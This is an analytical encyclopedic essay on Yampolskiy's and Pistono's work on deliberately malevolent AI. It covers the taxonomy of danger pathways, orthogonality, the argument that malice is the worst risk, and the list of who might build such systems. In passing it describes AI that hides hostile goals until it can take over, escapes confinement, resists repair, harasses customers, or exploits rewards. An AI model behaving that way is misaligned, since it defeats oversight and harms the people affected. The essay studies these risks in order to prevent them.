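# Deliberately malevolent AI and the lists of who might build it

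## What deliberately malevolent AI means and how the question arose

Malevolent AI is an AI system that someone has deliberately built or altered to have harmful aims. The term is used in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote two short papers centred on the idea. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous and separates intended harm from harm caused by mistakes. He wrote the second, *Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence* (2016), with the futurist Federico Pistono. Both papers start from the criticism that safety researchers had mostly studied accidental failures and neglected people who might want AI to do harm.

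Yampolskiy sometimes uses "malevolent" more loosely. In the taxonomy he applies it to a system that well-meaning engineers make by uploading the brain of an unvetted person, whose greed and envy grow with the machine's power. He classifies this case as a mistake. He also notes that communities disagree about what counts as malevolent. An AI that Islamic State built to enforce Sharia law might look malevolent in the West, and one that the West built to enforce liberal democracy might look malevolent to Islamic State. The narrow sense, in which somebody wanted the harm, excludes the uploaded brain. It is less useful for resolving the disagreement between communities, because people who impose a creed by force seldom think of it as harm.

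### Builder, user and system

The builder of an AI system, its user, and the system itself may have different aims. Any or none of these aims may be harmful, so it helps to consider them separately.

In the familiar case, called misuse, the builder of an AI system means no harm but a user does. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, compares a general-purpose system to a hammer, which is made for harmless purposes but can be used as a weapon. The proceedings give bioterrorism as an example. By the same comparison, a system that its builder tuned for harm is a weapon from the start, and the proceedings give the example of PoisonGPT, a language model made to spread misinformation.

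The user of such a system may not know that it is malicious. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can take add-ons called skills, and a person who installs a malicious skill may want only the help that its writer advertised. It is hard in practice to tell a malicious writer from a careless one. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection for testing software that detects bad skills, labels 8,779 of its 182,699 source records "malicious", which requires evidence of intentional wrongdoing. It labels another 1,451 as vulnerable, meaning that they have a weakness an attacker could exploit, but there is not enough evidence that anyone put it there on purpose. It labels 29,840 "uncertain", more than three times as many as it labels malicious.

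Harm can also occur without ill will. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of how to trace agents back to the people who run them, gives the example of a customer-retention agent instructed to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-laden follow-up messages work, sends more of them, and ends up harassing customers. Safety researchers would call this an accident because nobody wanted the harassment.

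The retention agent's aims are distinct from its owner's intentions. A system's "aims" can simply mean the states of the world its behaviour works to bring about, without implying feelings or an inner life. The agent aims for low cancellation rates, regardless of the means. Another system's aims could themselves be hostile, and that hostility may have been put there by a builder or have arisen in training against the builder's wishes. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, draw the same distinction for the extreme case in which AI kills all or almost all of humanity. They ask whether the deaths were intended and, if so, whether by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself.

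AI is malevolent in the narrow sense when a person's harmful intent becomes the system's aim. That person need not be the original builder. Yampolskiy imagines someone breaking into a medical system designed to find a cure for cancer and reversing the sign of its objective, so that it works to maximise the number of cancer cases. This is different from a criminal asking an ordinary chatbot for help with a fraud, because the chatbot's aims do not change.

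### Alignment and the orthogonality thesis

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, whether or not those aims are good. Misalignment is the failure to do so. If a doomsday cult built a system to kill people and the system tried to kill them, it would be aligned with its makers. Malevolent AI and misaligned AI can therefore cause similar damage for nearly opposite reasons, and better alignment methods would do nothing by themselves to stop a malevolent builder.

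Pistono and Yampolskiy rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to explain how a very intelligent machine could hold malicious goals, which one might expect it to reject. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any purpose. He pictures intelligence and final goals (what an agent wants for its own sake) as two axes at right angles, and holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human beings in intellect, could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an agent with a strong desire to be stupid might not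 stay intelligent for long.

If goals can vary this freely, they can be malicious. Pistono and Yampolskiy add that someone could introduce malicious goals during the original design or later, when a buyer supplies the goals for a ready-made system. Yampolskiy had already predicted such ready-made software in the taxonomy, under the label "just add goals".

There is a gap in this step, because Bostrom's thesis is about what is logically possible. He says in a footnote that it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for people who know how to build one, and a malevolent builder would have to do this in practice. Bostrom also remarks that simple goals, such as making paperclips, would be easier to install than anything like the full set of human values. If that is right, the difficulty depends on the kind of malice. Indiscriminate destruction is a fairly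 simple goal. A dictator who wants a system to crush his enemies, spare his friends and obey him for decades faces much the same problem as a benevolent designer, because the system must grasp a great many distinctions. Bostrom does give a reason to be interested in who the builders are. Where designers can make a system stably pursue a goal of their choosing, knowing who they are and what they want is a way of predicting what the system will do.

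Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* answers two objections that philosophers have raised to the thesis. The first is that moral reasoning is part of reasoning, so a machine better than us at everything else would be better at ethics too. Dung accepts that this might be true, but argues that a superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers and still not care what they recommend. If it wanted only paperclips, it would have no motive to change its goal, because doing so would normally mean fewer paperclips. The second objection combines two views that are reasonably popular among philosophers: that there are knowable moral facts, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby moved to do it. A superintelligence would know the facts and so, it seems, would have to act on them. Dung replies that the second view only restricts what we may call a sincere moral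 judgement. A machine that said killing is wrong and then killed everyone would not count as judging sincerely, but it would be no less dangerous.

Dung also offers evidence from how engineers build AI now. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a numerical reward that its designers specify, and they can train systems to excel at more or less any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have found exploits that let them collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the broad competence that a superintelligence would need. It therefore looks feasible for malevolent builders to make a narrow, harmful system, but whether they could make a harmful generalist is less certain.

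Language models have revived the objection. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), orthogonality does not apply to them, because a model that learns from human writing absorbs human values along with human knowledge, and its answers must normally be both correct and good to satisfy users. This claim concerns what such models do by default, which a malevolent builder by definition does not want. Yampolskiy's taxonomy already mentions people who deliberately train an AI on unsafe data. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) sides with Bostrom, noting that sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), invented facts and unsafe use of tools have persisted as models became much more capable. This is decent evidence that capability does not bring good conduct with it, but weaker evidence about goals, since a model can make up facts without aiming at anything bad.

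### What safety researchers were writing about

Around 2012, most academic writing on the conduct of intelligent machines was called machine ethics. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox complained that the great majority of it did little more than argue over which school of ethics, such as Kantian or utilitarian, to build into machines of roughly human intelligence or below. They wanted an engineering discipline for machines far above that level. In their account, a superintelligence whose goals leave out human welfare competes with people for matter and energy without malice, and wins because it is stronger. Even a well-meant goal could end badly, since a machine told only to maximise happiness might reduce people to passively receiving electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres.

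Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, summed up the worry of the time as a fear that superintelligent machines would be "too dumb to possess commonsense". Similarly, the Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* called the Hollywood picture of machines that spontaneously turn evil "just silly" and described the real trouble as an AI that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what we want. Yampolskiy also thought a machine that wakes up and rebels was probably the least likely route to a dangerous AI, but he differed from his colleagues in attributing the remaining danger to human malice as well as human error.

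In *Fighting malevolent AI*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, Yampolskiy estimated that the world had roughly 10,000 AI researchers, of whom about 100 worked full time on how general-purpose systems might fail. He thought only about a dozen of those had formal training in the relevant sciences. He does not say how he reached these round figures. With so few people working on AI failures, it is perhaps unsurprising that they had left a topic uncovered.

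### Hazardous intelligent software

Yampolskiy came to the topic from computer security, where malice is the normal assumption. His *Leakproofing the Singularity Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem* (2012) is mainly about how to confine a dangerous AI, but it also introduced the term "hazardous intelligent software". He notes that software controls trading, power stations, pensions and traffic lights, and that a serious design flaw in any of these could cause a disaster by accident. He uses "hazardous software" for programs written to do harm, such as viruses, worms, spyware and Trojan horses, which can cause damage directly or sabotage the legitimate programs that critical systems depend on. Hazardous intelligent software would be such a program with the abilities of a true artificial intelligence, and he expected it to pose risks that no existing malware had posed.

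*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers classify malware, defines malware by the harmful intent of a designer, developer or deployer. A program that damages a computer without such intent is not malware, however bad the damage. Malevolent AI is defined more narrowly, because an ordinary program can count as malware if a criminal deploys it for harm, whereas a criminal's use of an ordinary AI system is misuse. The review also describes a practical difficulty that malevolent AI would share. To establish what a program is for, an analyst may need to find out who wrote it, and malware authors try to prevent that.

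Yampolskiy wanted to borrow a concept from security research and also its routine practice of publishing attacks on computer systems alongside defences, which he credited with keeping the two sides in balance. AI safety had hundreds of papers on how to make a safe machine but, as far as he and Pistono knew, none on how to make a malevolent one. He compared his work to that of a medical researcher who studies how diseases arise and spread in order to fight them. He and Pistono asked colleagues to keep looking for specific problems that might lead to a malevolent AI, but to publish solutions before releasing any problematic code.

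Security research is an imperfect model here, because a researcher who publishes a flaw is usually describing an existing program that its maker can repair. In 2016 no malevolent superintelligence existed, so defenders could learn only general lessons from the exercise. Security methods were also used at a later workshop at Arizona State University, where some 40 scientists, security specialists and policy experts split into attackers and defenders and played out AI disasters, TechCentral reported. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the workshop.

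### Funding and press

Musk also indirectly helped fund the two papers. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project (*$11M AI safety research program launched*). One award went to Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, gives the sum as $100,000 and lists both papers among the project's publications, each as a contribution to a conference workshop. Baum's team, working with Yampolskiy, was building a risk model of how people might come to create a superintelligence. The model has separate steps for whether humans will design a harmful superintelligence and whether a superintelligence will develop harmful behaviour on its own, which matches Yampolskiy's distinction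 between purpose and mistake.

Newspapers and magazines noticed Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper in May 2016, largely because of its title. SiliconANGLE's *New research paper explains how to create a malevolent AI* (2016), dated 20 May, told readers to think of "a computer virus on steroids", though it added that there were no known cases. Popular Science's *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do* mentioned Musk's part in the funding and compared the exercise to DARPA, the American military research agency, asking the public to invent weapons so that the threat could be met first in peaceful research. Its writer was not much alarmed, since everything on the list of horrors, from propaganda coups to engineered disease, was something people had already done or threatened to do to one another. This is fair as a remark about motives, and Pistono and Yampolskiy would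 hardly dispute it, but they were worried about people with the same motives having a far more capable tool.

Yampolskiy's own essay spread more widely than most of the coverage. The news site Phys.org published it on 13 June as *Fighting malevolent AI* (2016), and the World Economic Forum reprinted it under a new headline, *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*. The essay is about studying how someone might build such a system, so that others can prepare, and it doesn't describe any machine that he or Pistono had designed.

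## The case that intentional design is the most dangerous path

In 2015, Yampolskiy classified dangerous AI systems by when and why they become dangerous. A system can become dangerous before or after deployment. The cause can be inside the system, which may rewrite itself, or outside it, in deliberate acts, mistakes or the system's surroundings, which he called "environment". The table gives examples of his for each of the eight combinations of stage and cause.

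| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military develops killer robots; an insider sabotages the code | A hacker takes over a safe system; someone orders it to hurt people |
| By mistake | Designers choose goals that disregard human safety | The system mishears a spoken command and carries out the wrong one |
| Environment | Astronomers extract an AI of unknown character from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips the single bit that keeps the system friendly |
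| Independently | An AI that improves itself develops its own goals while it is still growing | A superhuman AI discards its friendliness as a bias, or behaves well for years until it can take over |

He conceded that real cases would be messier, because a system might pick up problems at both stages. The stages are hardest to separate for an AI that improves itself, and in that case he suggested asking whether it had passed human intelligence yet. The cells also differ greatly in plausibility. He described the flipped bit as highly unlikely, and the grid includes an AI from space alongside ordinary programming errors. Mistakes after deployment are the most varied group. For example, an interface that reads its user's thoughts might act on a nightmare, and an AI told to protect humanity might become an overly strict parent.

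Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) started from this grid when they classified AI risks in *The AI Risk Repository*, which by March 2026 covered 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Many entries did not fit, so over three rounds of revision the team replaced the four causes with two separate questions: whether a human or an AI causes the harm, and whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal. In Yampolskiy's grid only people act on purpose, so a machine that plots against its makers is in the same cell as one that merely drifts. Yampolskiy had also not defined deployment, so Slattery and colleagues defined it as the point at which end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

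### Deliberate harm before release

Yampolskiy gave most weight to military systems: robot soldiers, drones and cyberweapons. He attributed their prominence to militaries funding a majority of AI researchers, but gave no figure or source. At the time, a person approved each killing by an armed drone. He regarded this as a logistical rather than technical limitation that could disappear at any time. He cited the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and other organisations sought a ban on weapons that select and fire on targets without human approval.

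Military systems are an awkward example of malevolent AI because their builders do want them to harm someone, but would usually call the purpose defence. Yampolskiy ended his paper by saying that safety researchers needed to decide what is malevolent and what is "merely an incrementally more effective military weapon system", but he did not propose a way to tell them apart.

His next example is sabotage. One person with access, whether a programmer, a tester or "even janitor", can alter the software to make it unsafe, even if the project is benign and their colleagues mean well. He also wrote that hackers and government intelligence agencies often get into unfinished software projects and steal or modify the code.

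A less dramatic case is software for committing crimes, built to break the law on its builder's behalf and shield him from responsibility. Yampolskiy had read a news report about a program that bought illegal goods from hidden internet sites. He thought similar software, even with limited intelligence, could run illegal markets, trade on inside information, cheat on taxes and break into computers, and that with smarter systems criminals could automate practically every crime. These harms are real, but a program that cheats on taxes is far less dangerous than a superintelligence that tries to kill everyone, even though both belong in the same cell.

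### Deliberate harm after release

A safe system can become unsafe once other people have access to it. The simplest way is to lie to it, so that it does harm while acting correctly on false information. Someone might also order it to do something illegal or dangerous. Yampolskiy considered hacking more dangerous, because a small change to the system's goal could reverse its behaviour, as in his example of the cancer-curing AI. Hackers might want a direct benefit or might enjoy causing havoc. The results would be especially bad if the AI controlled a military robot.

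Other examples depend on the machine having something like a mind. He imagined a "cognitive" virus, an idea that would affect an AI the way some cults affect their recruits. If an AI cared about its own survival, or about a particular person, somebody could blackmail it by threatening either. Hackers or campaigners for machine rights might also help an unsafe AI escape from a laboratory where it was confined for testing and never meant for release. Some of them might sincerely believe that all intelligent beings should be free.

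The liberators act deliberately but do not want anyone to be harmed, so "on purpose" in this cell means that somebody intended the act, whether or not they intended the damage. The cell also mixes malevolent AI with misuse, since it includes both the hacker who reverses a system's goal and the user who gives harmful orders to an obedient system. Slattery and colleagues also include a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, which is plainly misuse.

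Risks that humans cause intentionally after deployment make up 18% of the collection compiled by Slattery and colleagues, the largest share of any combination of cause, intent and timing. Those caused intentionally by humans before deployment make up 2%. The people who compiled the original lists mostly thought of human malice as harmful use, and seldom as harmful design. The percentages measure only what these people chose to include, since Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk was.

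### The argument for putting malice first

Yampolskiy wrote that intentional malevolent design was the most important problem in AI safety, and four claims support this. A builder who wants harm can deliberately include every kind of flaw that might arise by accident, so the result can be at least as bad as any accident. Such a system is the hardest to defend against. Critics who doubt that accidental dangers will appear cannot use that argument against a danger someone creates on purpose. Researchers had also done almost no work on the subject, so a little might achieve a lot.

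The stakes depend on what a malevolent superintelligence would do. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) list the possibilities from least to most undesirable, though they admit that the order is subjective. The list begins with taking over resources such as money, land, water and computer hardware, followed by controlling governments and corporations, and releasing information hazards, which are true facts that are dangerous to spread. Total surveillance, extending even to thoughts, ranks as worse, followed by compulsory brain implants through which the AI could override people's minds, enslavement, and torture that the AI might prolong without limit by simulating its victims. They call killing the whole species "arguably the worst option for humans" because nobody can undo it, but they place destroying the planet or even the universe after it, followed by "unknown unknowns"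 that only a superintelligence could invent.

Yampolskiy shortened the list for general readers to six outcomes, ending with extinction, and added that a superintelligence might invent something worse. Both versions rank outcomes by how bad they are, not how likely. The ranking of torture is disputable because people who would rather die than suffer indefinitely would consider it worse than extinction, and this affects the rest of the argument.

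Pistono and Yampolskiy thought a clever malevolent AI would avoid open force for as long as possible, because people would notice it, and would work through companies, lobbying and political confusion. This fits poorly with the taxonomy, where weapons are the leading example of deliberate danger. Robot soldiers and a scheming superintelligence are quite different threats, and evidence that militaries are building the first is little help in judging whether anyone could build the second.

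### The inclusion argument

Yampolskiy's reasoning about flaws, which could be called the inclusion argument, assumes that a malevolent builder could make any dangerous system that might arise by accident. If so, the worst system he could make would be at least as harmful as the worst accidental one. He could also combine several flaws that would rarely occur together by chance. Pistono and Yampolskiy gave the assumption some support by remarking that reversing the standard safety advice would in many cases produce a purposefully dangerous system.

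But the premise is too strong for real builders, who can only install flaws they know how to produce, and only in systems they can build. If a well-funded laboratory accidentally made a superintelligence with bad goals, a doomsday cult could not copy the mistake without matching the laboratory's skill. Some flaws also interfere with each other. A machine that constantly misunderstands spoken commands may be dangerous, but it would be of little use to someone trying to take over the world. A builder with a plan wants a reliable system, so he has reason to leave out many flaws.

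The argument also changed slightly between versions, from a claim about possibility to one about probability. In the taxonomy, Yampolskiy wrote that purposeful design "can include" the other kinds of unsafe component. In his popular essay, he wrote that it is "just as likely to include" them, and the same words appear in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016). A malevolent project can suffer the same bugs and misjudgements as a well-meaning one, in addition to the harm it intends. That is a reasonable argument that a malevolent project is more dangerous than a well-meaning project of equal ability, but it doesn't show that malevolent projects are the larger danger overall, because there may be very few of them.

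As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 well-meaning projects and two malevolent ones, and harm is measured on a scale where 100 is the worst possible disaster.

| | Well-meaning projects | Malevolent projects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 1,000 | 2 |
| Chance that each ends in disaster | 1 in 200 | 1 in 4 |
| Harm from each disaster | 40 | 100 |
| Expected harm per project | 0.2 | 25 |
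| Total expected harm | 200 | 50 |

Each malevolent project is 125 times as dangerous as a well-meaning one, yet the well-meaning projects account for four times as much expected harm in total. With eight malevolent projects, the totals would be equal. If better engineering cut the chance of an accident to 1 in 1,000, the expected harm from accidents would fall to 40, and malice would be the larger risk even with only two malevolent projects. The inclusion argument is only about the harm from each disaster, but the comparison also depends on how many people will try and how often they will succeed.

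Even the difference in harm may be smaller than it looks. Yampolskiy's own list of mistakes after deployment includes an AI that kills people to protect itself or to simplify its model of the world. If an accident can cause extinction, and nothing worse can happen to people, then malice doesn't make the worst case any worse for them. Giving both kinds of disaster a harm of 100 in the example would raise the accidental total to 500, ten times the malevolent one. Malice adds more if endless torture is worse than extinction, because a system with indifferent goals has little reason to hurt people for its own sake. But accidents could conceivably produce hostile goals too, as with Yampolskiy's cosmic ray. Many malevolent builders would also want something well short of the worst case, such as criminals who want money and so need their victims alive and earning.

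In 2016 nobody had real figures to fill in this table. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compiled a timeline of 16 AI failures between 1959 and 2016, including a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983 and a factory robot that killed a man in 2015. They excluded failures caused by hacking or other intentional acts, so the timeline cannot show how often malice was responsible. They predicted that accidental failures and premeditated incidents would both become more frequent and severe as AI grew more capable, but this doesn't settle how the two would compare.

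In his only comparison of likelihood, Yampolskiy ranked a rebellious machine last but did not say whether deliberate acts or poor design came first, so the comparison does not settle the matter. His low estimate for rebellion is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the taxonomy, where he described self-improvement as one of the most likely ways to create a superintelligence and warned that a self-improving system might become self-aware and pursue its own goals.

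### Defending against a hostile builder

Malice is harder to defend against than a fault, partly because the builder will not cooperate. A careful laboratory can fix a problem it learns about, but a malevolent builder may be pleased to hear of it. Pistono and Yampolskiy hoped that safety researchers might one day be able to repair a malevolent AI and make it friendly, but they expected its makers to equip it with defences against such repairs. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concluded that a safety mechanism that cannot resist malevolent people does not count as a working one.

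They went further and proposed that every security system eventually fails, citing picked locks, prison escapes, forged signatures, bribed police officers and many other breaches. Ordinary security can survive occasional failures, they argued, but one failure involving a superintelligence might be final. Safety would therefore require that no attack ever succeed, which they considered unachievable. Their list shows that determined people often get past protections, but not that deliberate attacks are harder to stop than accidents. In the same paper, they proposed a matching rule for accidents, that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it.

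Much of the difficulty with malevolent AI comes from having an intelligent opponent, but an AI that turns out badly by accident can be one too. The taxonomy includes Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a system passes every test for years while waiting for its chance. Defenders would then face deliberate concealment that no human intended. They might be worse off in some ways, since they would have trusted the system with access they would refuse a known enemy.

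Human builders also have weaknesses that software faults lack, since they need money, equipment and helpers, and can be afraid of prison. Yampolskiy acknowledged this indirectly when he wrote that very little could be done until the law treated the creation of malevolent AI as a crime. He was most pessimistic about a world in which AI was already widespread, where he thought little could be done about deliberate harm before or after release. One proposed remedy was a benevolent superintelligence powerful enough to prevent anyone from making a malevolent one. He thought this might work but was very likely to fail, because the malevolent system might come first or the benevolent one might not be strong enough. The claim that deliberate malice is the hardest danger to defend against is therefore plausible for builders who are skilled, secretive and hard to deter, but doubtful for others.

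### Scepticism about accidental danger

Many critics of AI safety research thought the dangers it predicted were side effects of particular designs and might never appear in real systems. Yampolskiy, who called these critics "AI risk deniers", replied that this objection does not apply to systems designed to be dangerous. That much is correct, because someone who doubts that engineers will build a homicidal machine by accident can still believe that a person might try to build one on purpose.

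The economist Bryan Caplan made much the same concession in a 2016 Econlib post answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk. Caplan thought it was a weak argument to worry that AIs would not automatically be nice, since no creature or group is automatically nice. He did find it plausible that some AIs would be dangerously un-nice, but only because many governments would make them that way on purpose. He denied that this was any scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. A greater role for AI in nuclear politics made him slightly less worried, given the part that human error and passion have played there.

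Caplan's reply avoids Yampolskiy's defence by accepting the malice and disputing how much difference the AI makes. A sceptic who doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence can also accept the malice, since a malevolent builder needs the technology to work as much as a benevolent one does. Arguments about accidents assume that someone will build one too. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, in MIT Technology Review, attributes the risk to deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who set it up, even if the machine never becomes spontaneously malevolent. The argument from deliberate malice doesn't need the doubtful step in which a well-meant system goes wrong, but it still assumes a superintelligence and adds the assumption that somebody will have both the wish and the ability to build a malevolent one.

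At this point Yampolskiy drew the fairly modest conclusion that the critics could not undermine AI safety research "as a significant subfield of cybersecurity". Their doubts, if sound, would still count against research on preventing accidental misalignment, which most people in the field were doing.

### How much work existed in 2016

Claims that researchers have neglected intentionally malevolent AI vary in scope. In the abstract of their 2016 paper, Pistono and Yampolskiy made the narrowest claim, which concerns only publications on how to design a malevolent machine. In the conclusion, they made the much broader claim that intentional malice in design "has not been addressed in scientific literature". Yampolskiy had earlier claimed only that his taxonomy was, to the best of his knowledge, the first systematic attempt to classify the pathways to malevolent AI.

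The broad version of the claim is wrong. Computer scientists had studied malicious software for decades, and Pistono and Yampolskiy took that research as their model. The programs had little intelligence, but the research was entirely about malicious design. The taxonomy, which discusses deliberately dangerous AI at some length, had also appeared the year before their paper.

Autonomous weapons create a dilemma for the claim that malevolent AI had been neglected. The campaign against killer robots was already arguing in public about machines designed to kill. It objected to letting machines decide to use violence, an objection that would apply even to a decent government's weapons. If autonomous weapons still count as malevolent AI, then militaries, their engineers and their opponents had been giving the subject a great deal of attention. If they don't count, the neglect claim is safer, but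 Yampolskiy loses his most concrete evidence that people were building such systems.

The taxonomy cites Floridi and Sanders's *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (2001) when it introduces the idea of evil AI by design, but their subject was nearly the opposite. Philosophers traditionally separate moral evil, such as torture, for which people are responsible, from natural evil, such as earthquakes. Floridi and Sanders proposed a further kind for harm that comes from artificial agents. They judged an action evil by the damage it does to whoever or whatever it affects, so an action can be evil even if nobody intended it.

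They accepted that people remain accountable for artificial things whose behaviour depends directly on human behaviour, such as pollution. But they compared an autonomous program to a child, whose parents are not normally responsible for its sins. They mentioned only in passing that the creators of such programs may be malevolent, and the comparison with parents works badly for a builder who wanted the harm. Their paper does not fill the gap that Pistono and Yampolskiy pointed to.

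The closest earlier work on superintelligence was probably Turchin's *A Map* (2015), a chart of the ways advanced AI could fail and cause human extinction. Turchin arranged the failures by the AI's stage of development: before it begins to improve itself, while it is escaping confinement, and after it has taken over the world. He included systems that stop because they run into technical or philosophical problems. Pistono and Yampolskiy borrowed several examples from the map, among them an AI whose goals include causing suffering. Turchin listed what such a system might do, but he did not sort the failures by whether anybody had wanted them. Pistono and Yampolskiy added the people who might want them.

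The narrow claim therefore holds up against these comparisons. Before 2016 there was research on malicious programs, a campaign against autonomous weapons and a literature on superintelligence going wrong, but little connected them. Pistono and Yampolskiy had a fair case that somebody should study the people who might deliberately build a dangerous general-purpose AI. Neglect is a reason to look into a problem, but a problem can be neglected because it is small. The size of this one depended largely on who the builders might be and what they could do.

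## The lists of who might build it

Pistono and Yampolskiy named eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try to create a malevolent AI, and gave the motive of each in a phrase. They stressed how common such attempts would be and how many different actors could make them. Their list runs from the military to AI safety researchers, but the entries are easier to compare when grouped by motive.

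| What the actor wants | Entry | Motive given |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction itself | Doomsday cults | To bring about the end of the world by any means |
| | Depressed people | To die by suicide, with an AI as the means |
| Dominance | Military | To achieve dominance with cyberweapons and robot soldiers |
| | Governments | To establish hegemony, control people or bring down other governments |
| | Corporations | To gain a monopoly by destroying competitors illegally |
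| | Villains | To take over the world |
| Gain | Black hats (malicious hackers) | To steal information or resources, or destroy infrastructure |
| | Psychopaths | To get their names into the history books |
| | Criminals | To have a system take the risk and responsibility for them |
| | Unethical AI safety researchers | To justify their funding and keep their jobs |
| No harm | AI risk deniers | To show that AI is not a risk, neglecting caution as a result |

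Of the actors listed, only the doomsday cult wants other people destroyed as an end in itself. The depressed person wants to die, and Pistono and Yampolskiy do not say whether anyone else would die too. Some black hats want to wreck things, and others want to steal them. Most of the remaining actors need the world to keep running. A monopolist needs customers, and a psychopath who wants to be in the history books needs other people to survive.

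The actors who want dominance could still do enormous damage. Pistono and Yampolskiy's scale of bad outcomes includes total surveillance and enslavement, which a government or villain seeking control might want. But the inclusion argument depends on a builder willing to include every flaw he can think of. Among the eleven, only the cult comes close to that, since the others would want an AI that obeys them.

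### Risk deniers and safety researchers

AI risk deniers do not belong on a list of malevolent builders. If someone sets out to prove that AI is safe, skips the precautions and builds something dangerous, the result is an accident. Pistono and Yampolskiy themselves distinguish intentional from unintentional ways for a system to become malevolent just before the list. In his popular essay of June 2016, Yampolskiy changed the entry to describe people who make errors, or run into problems, that undermine their own argument, which makes it clearer that they are careless.

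Yampolskiy defined the group more fully some years later, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He used "denier" for someone who rejects any concern about AI, including concern about systems already in use. He thought "skeptic" a fair name for people who doubt only the danger from a future superintelligence, because the evidence there is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. He called self-described skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings", though he thought they were making a very serious mistake. He did suspect that money sways some researchers and technology executives whose careers depend on AI, but a conflict of interest is not the same as a wish to do harm.

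Unethical safety researchers are a harder case because they would build a problematic system on purpose. Their motive, though, is money. To attract more funding, they need a danger that frightens people but can be brought under control. Their system would fit the narrow definition of malevolent AI, but they would want the harm to stay small. The 2016 paper raised concerns about funding too. According to Yampolskiy, some senior researchers contacted him and Pistono because they feared it might harm the future development and funding of AI research.

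### Occupations, motives and diagnoses

The eleven labels describe different kinds of things. The military and corporations are institutions, while black hats are defined by a skill, villains by an ambition, and depressed people and psychopaths, roughly speaking, by a diagnosis. One person can fit several entries, such as a depressed hacker employed by an army. Some entries also fall wholly or mostly within others, since a military is part of a government and most black hats are criminals. Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy also mixed two kinds of actor, giving government intelligence agencies as an example of hackers.

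Diagnoses are the least helpful labels because they cover many people and predict very little. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts sociopaths and psychopaths at around 3 per cent of the population, which would be about 240 million people worldwide, and almost none of them will ever try to build a dangerous AI. People who are not psychopaths also want fame.

Pistono and Yampolskiy gave a national military and a single suicidal person one line each in their list. They acknowledged that the actors would have different goals and resources and "varying degrees of competence and success", but they did not say which actors had which or estimate how likely any of them was to try.

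One reason may be that Yampolskiy did not expect resources to matter much. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argued in 2016 that falling hardware costs would bring advanced AI within reach of lone inventors and small teams, and that the first artificial general intelligence, a system that can switch between any tasks as people do, might come "out of a garage". But FJehn (2026) points out in *Who shapes global risk?*, an online review of writing about dangerous actors, that very few companies build powerful new models because the work takes so much electricity and computing power.

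A poorer actor could start from somebody else's system. Pistono and Yampolskiy thought that widely available code might let people without much technical skill turn a safe AI into a malevolent one. This makes it more plausible that a cult, criminal or psychopath would alter an existing AI than build one from scratch, but the list does not distinguish between altering and building.

### How the list travelled and whom it missed

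For the popular essay, Yampolskiy cut the list to nine, leaving out villains and depressed people. He also strengthened the paper's claim that various actors "can" attempt to create a malevolent AI, writing that they "will likely" do so. He added that his research made it possible to profile potential perpetrators and anticipate the types of attack, but he still described each of the nine in only a phrase, which is little detail for a profile.

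The following year, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) repeated all eleven entries almost word for word. Its nine authors, a mix of philosophers and engineers that included Yampolskiy, wrote it after a week of discussions at the Dagstuhl computer science centre in Germany. The paper dropped the warning that the list was far from comprehensive and introduced the entries as examples of people "we should be concerned about". It added no cases or estimates, so it is not independent support for the original list.

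The same section of their paper describes a case that the list does not cover. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversation, and members of the public quickly taught it to make offensive remarks. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. The people who corrupted Tay did so on purpose, many of them presumably for fun, which none of the eleven entries includes as a motive.

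Other omissions are more serious. The 2016 list has no entry for disloyal employees, though Yampolskiy had worried in his taxonomy about insiders who sabotage a project. Its only terrorists are the cults, so it leaves out anyone who would attack for a political cause. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds people who have lost their livelihoods to automation and want revenge.

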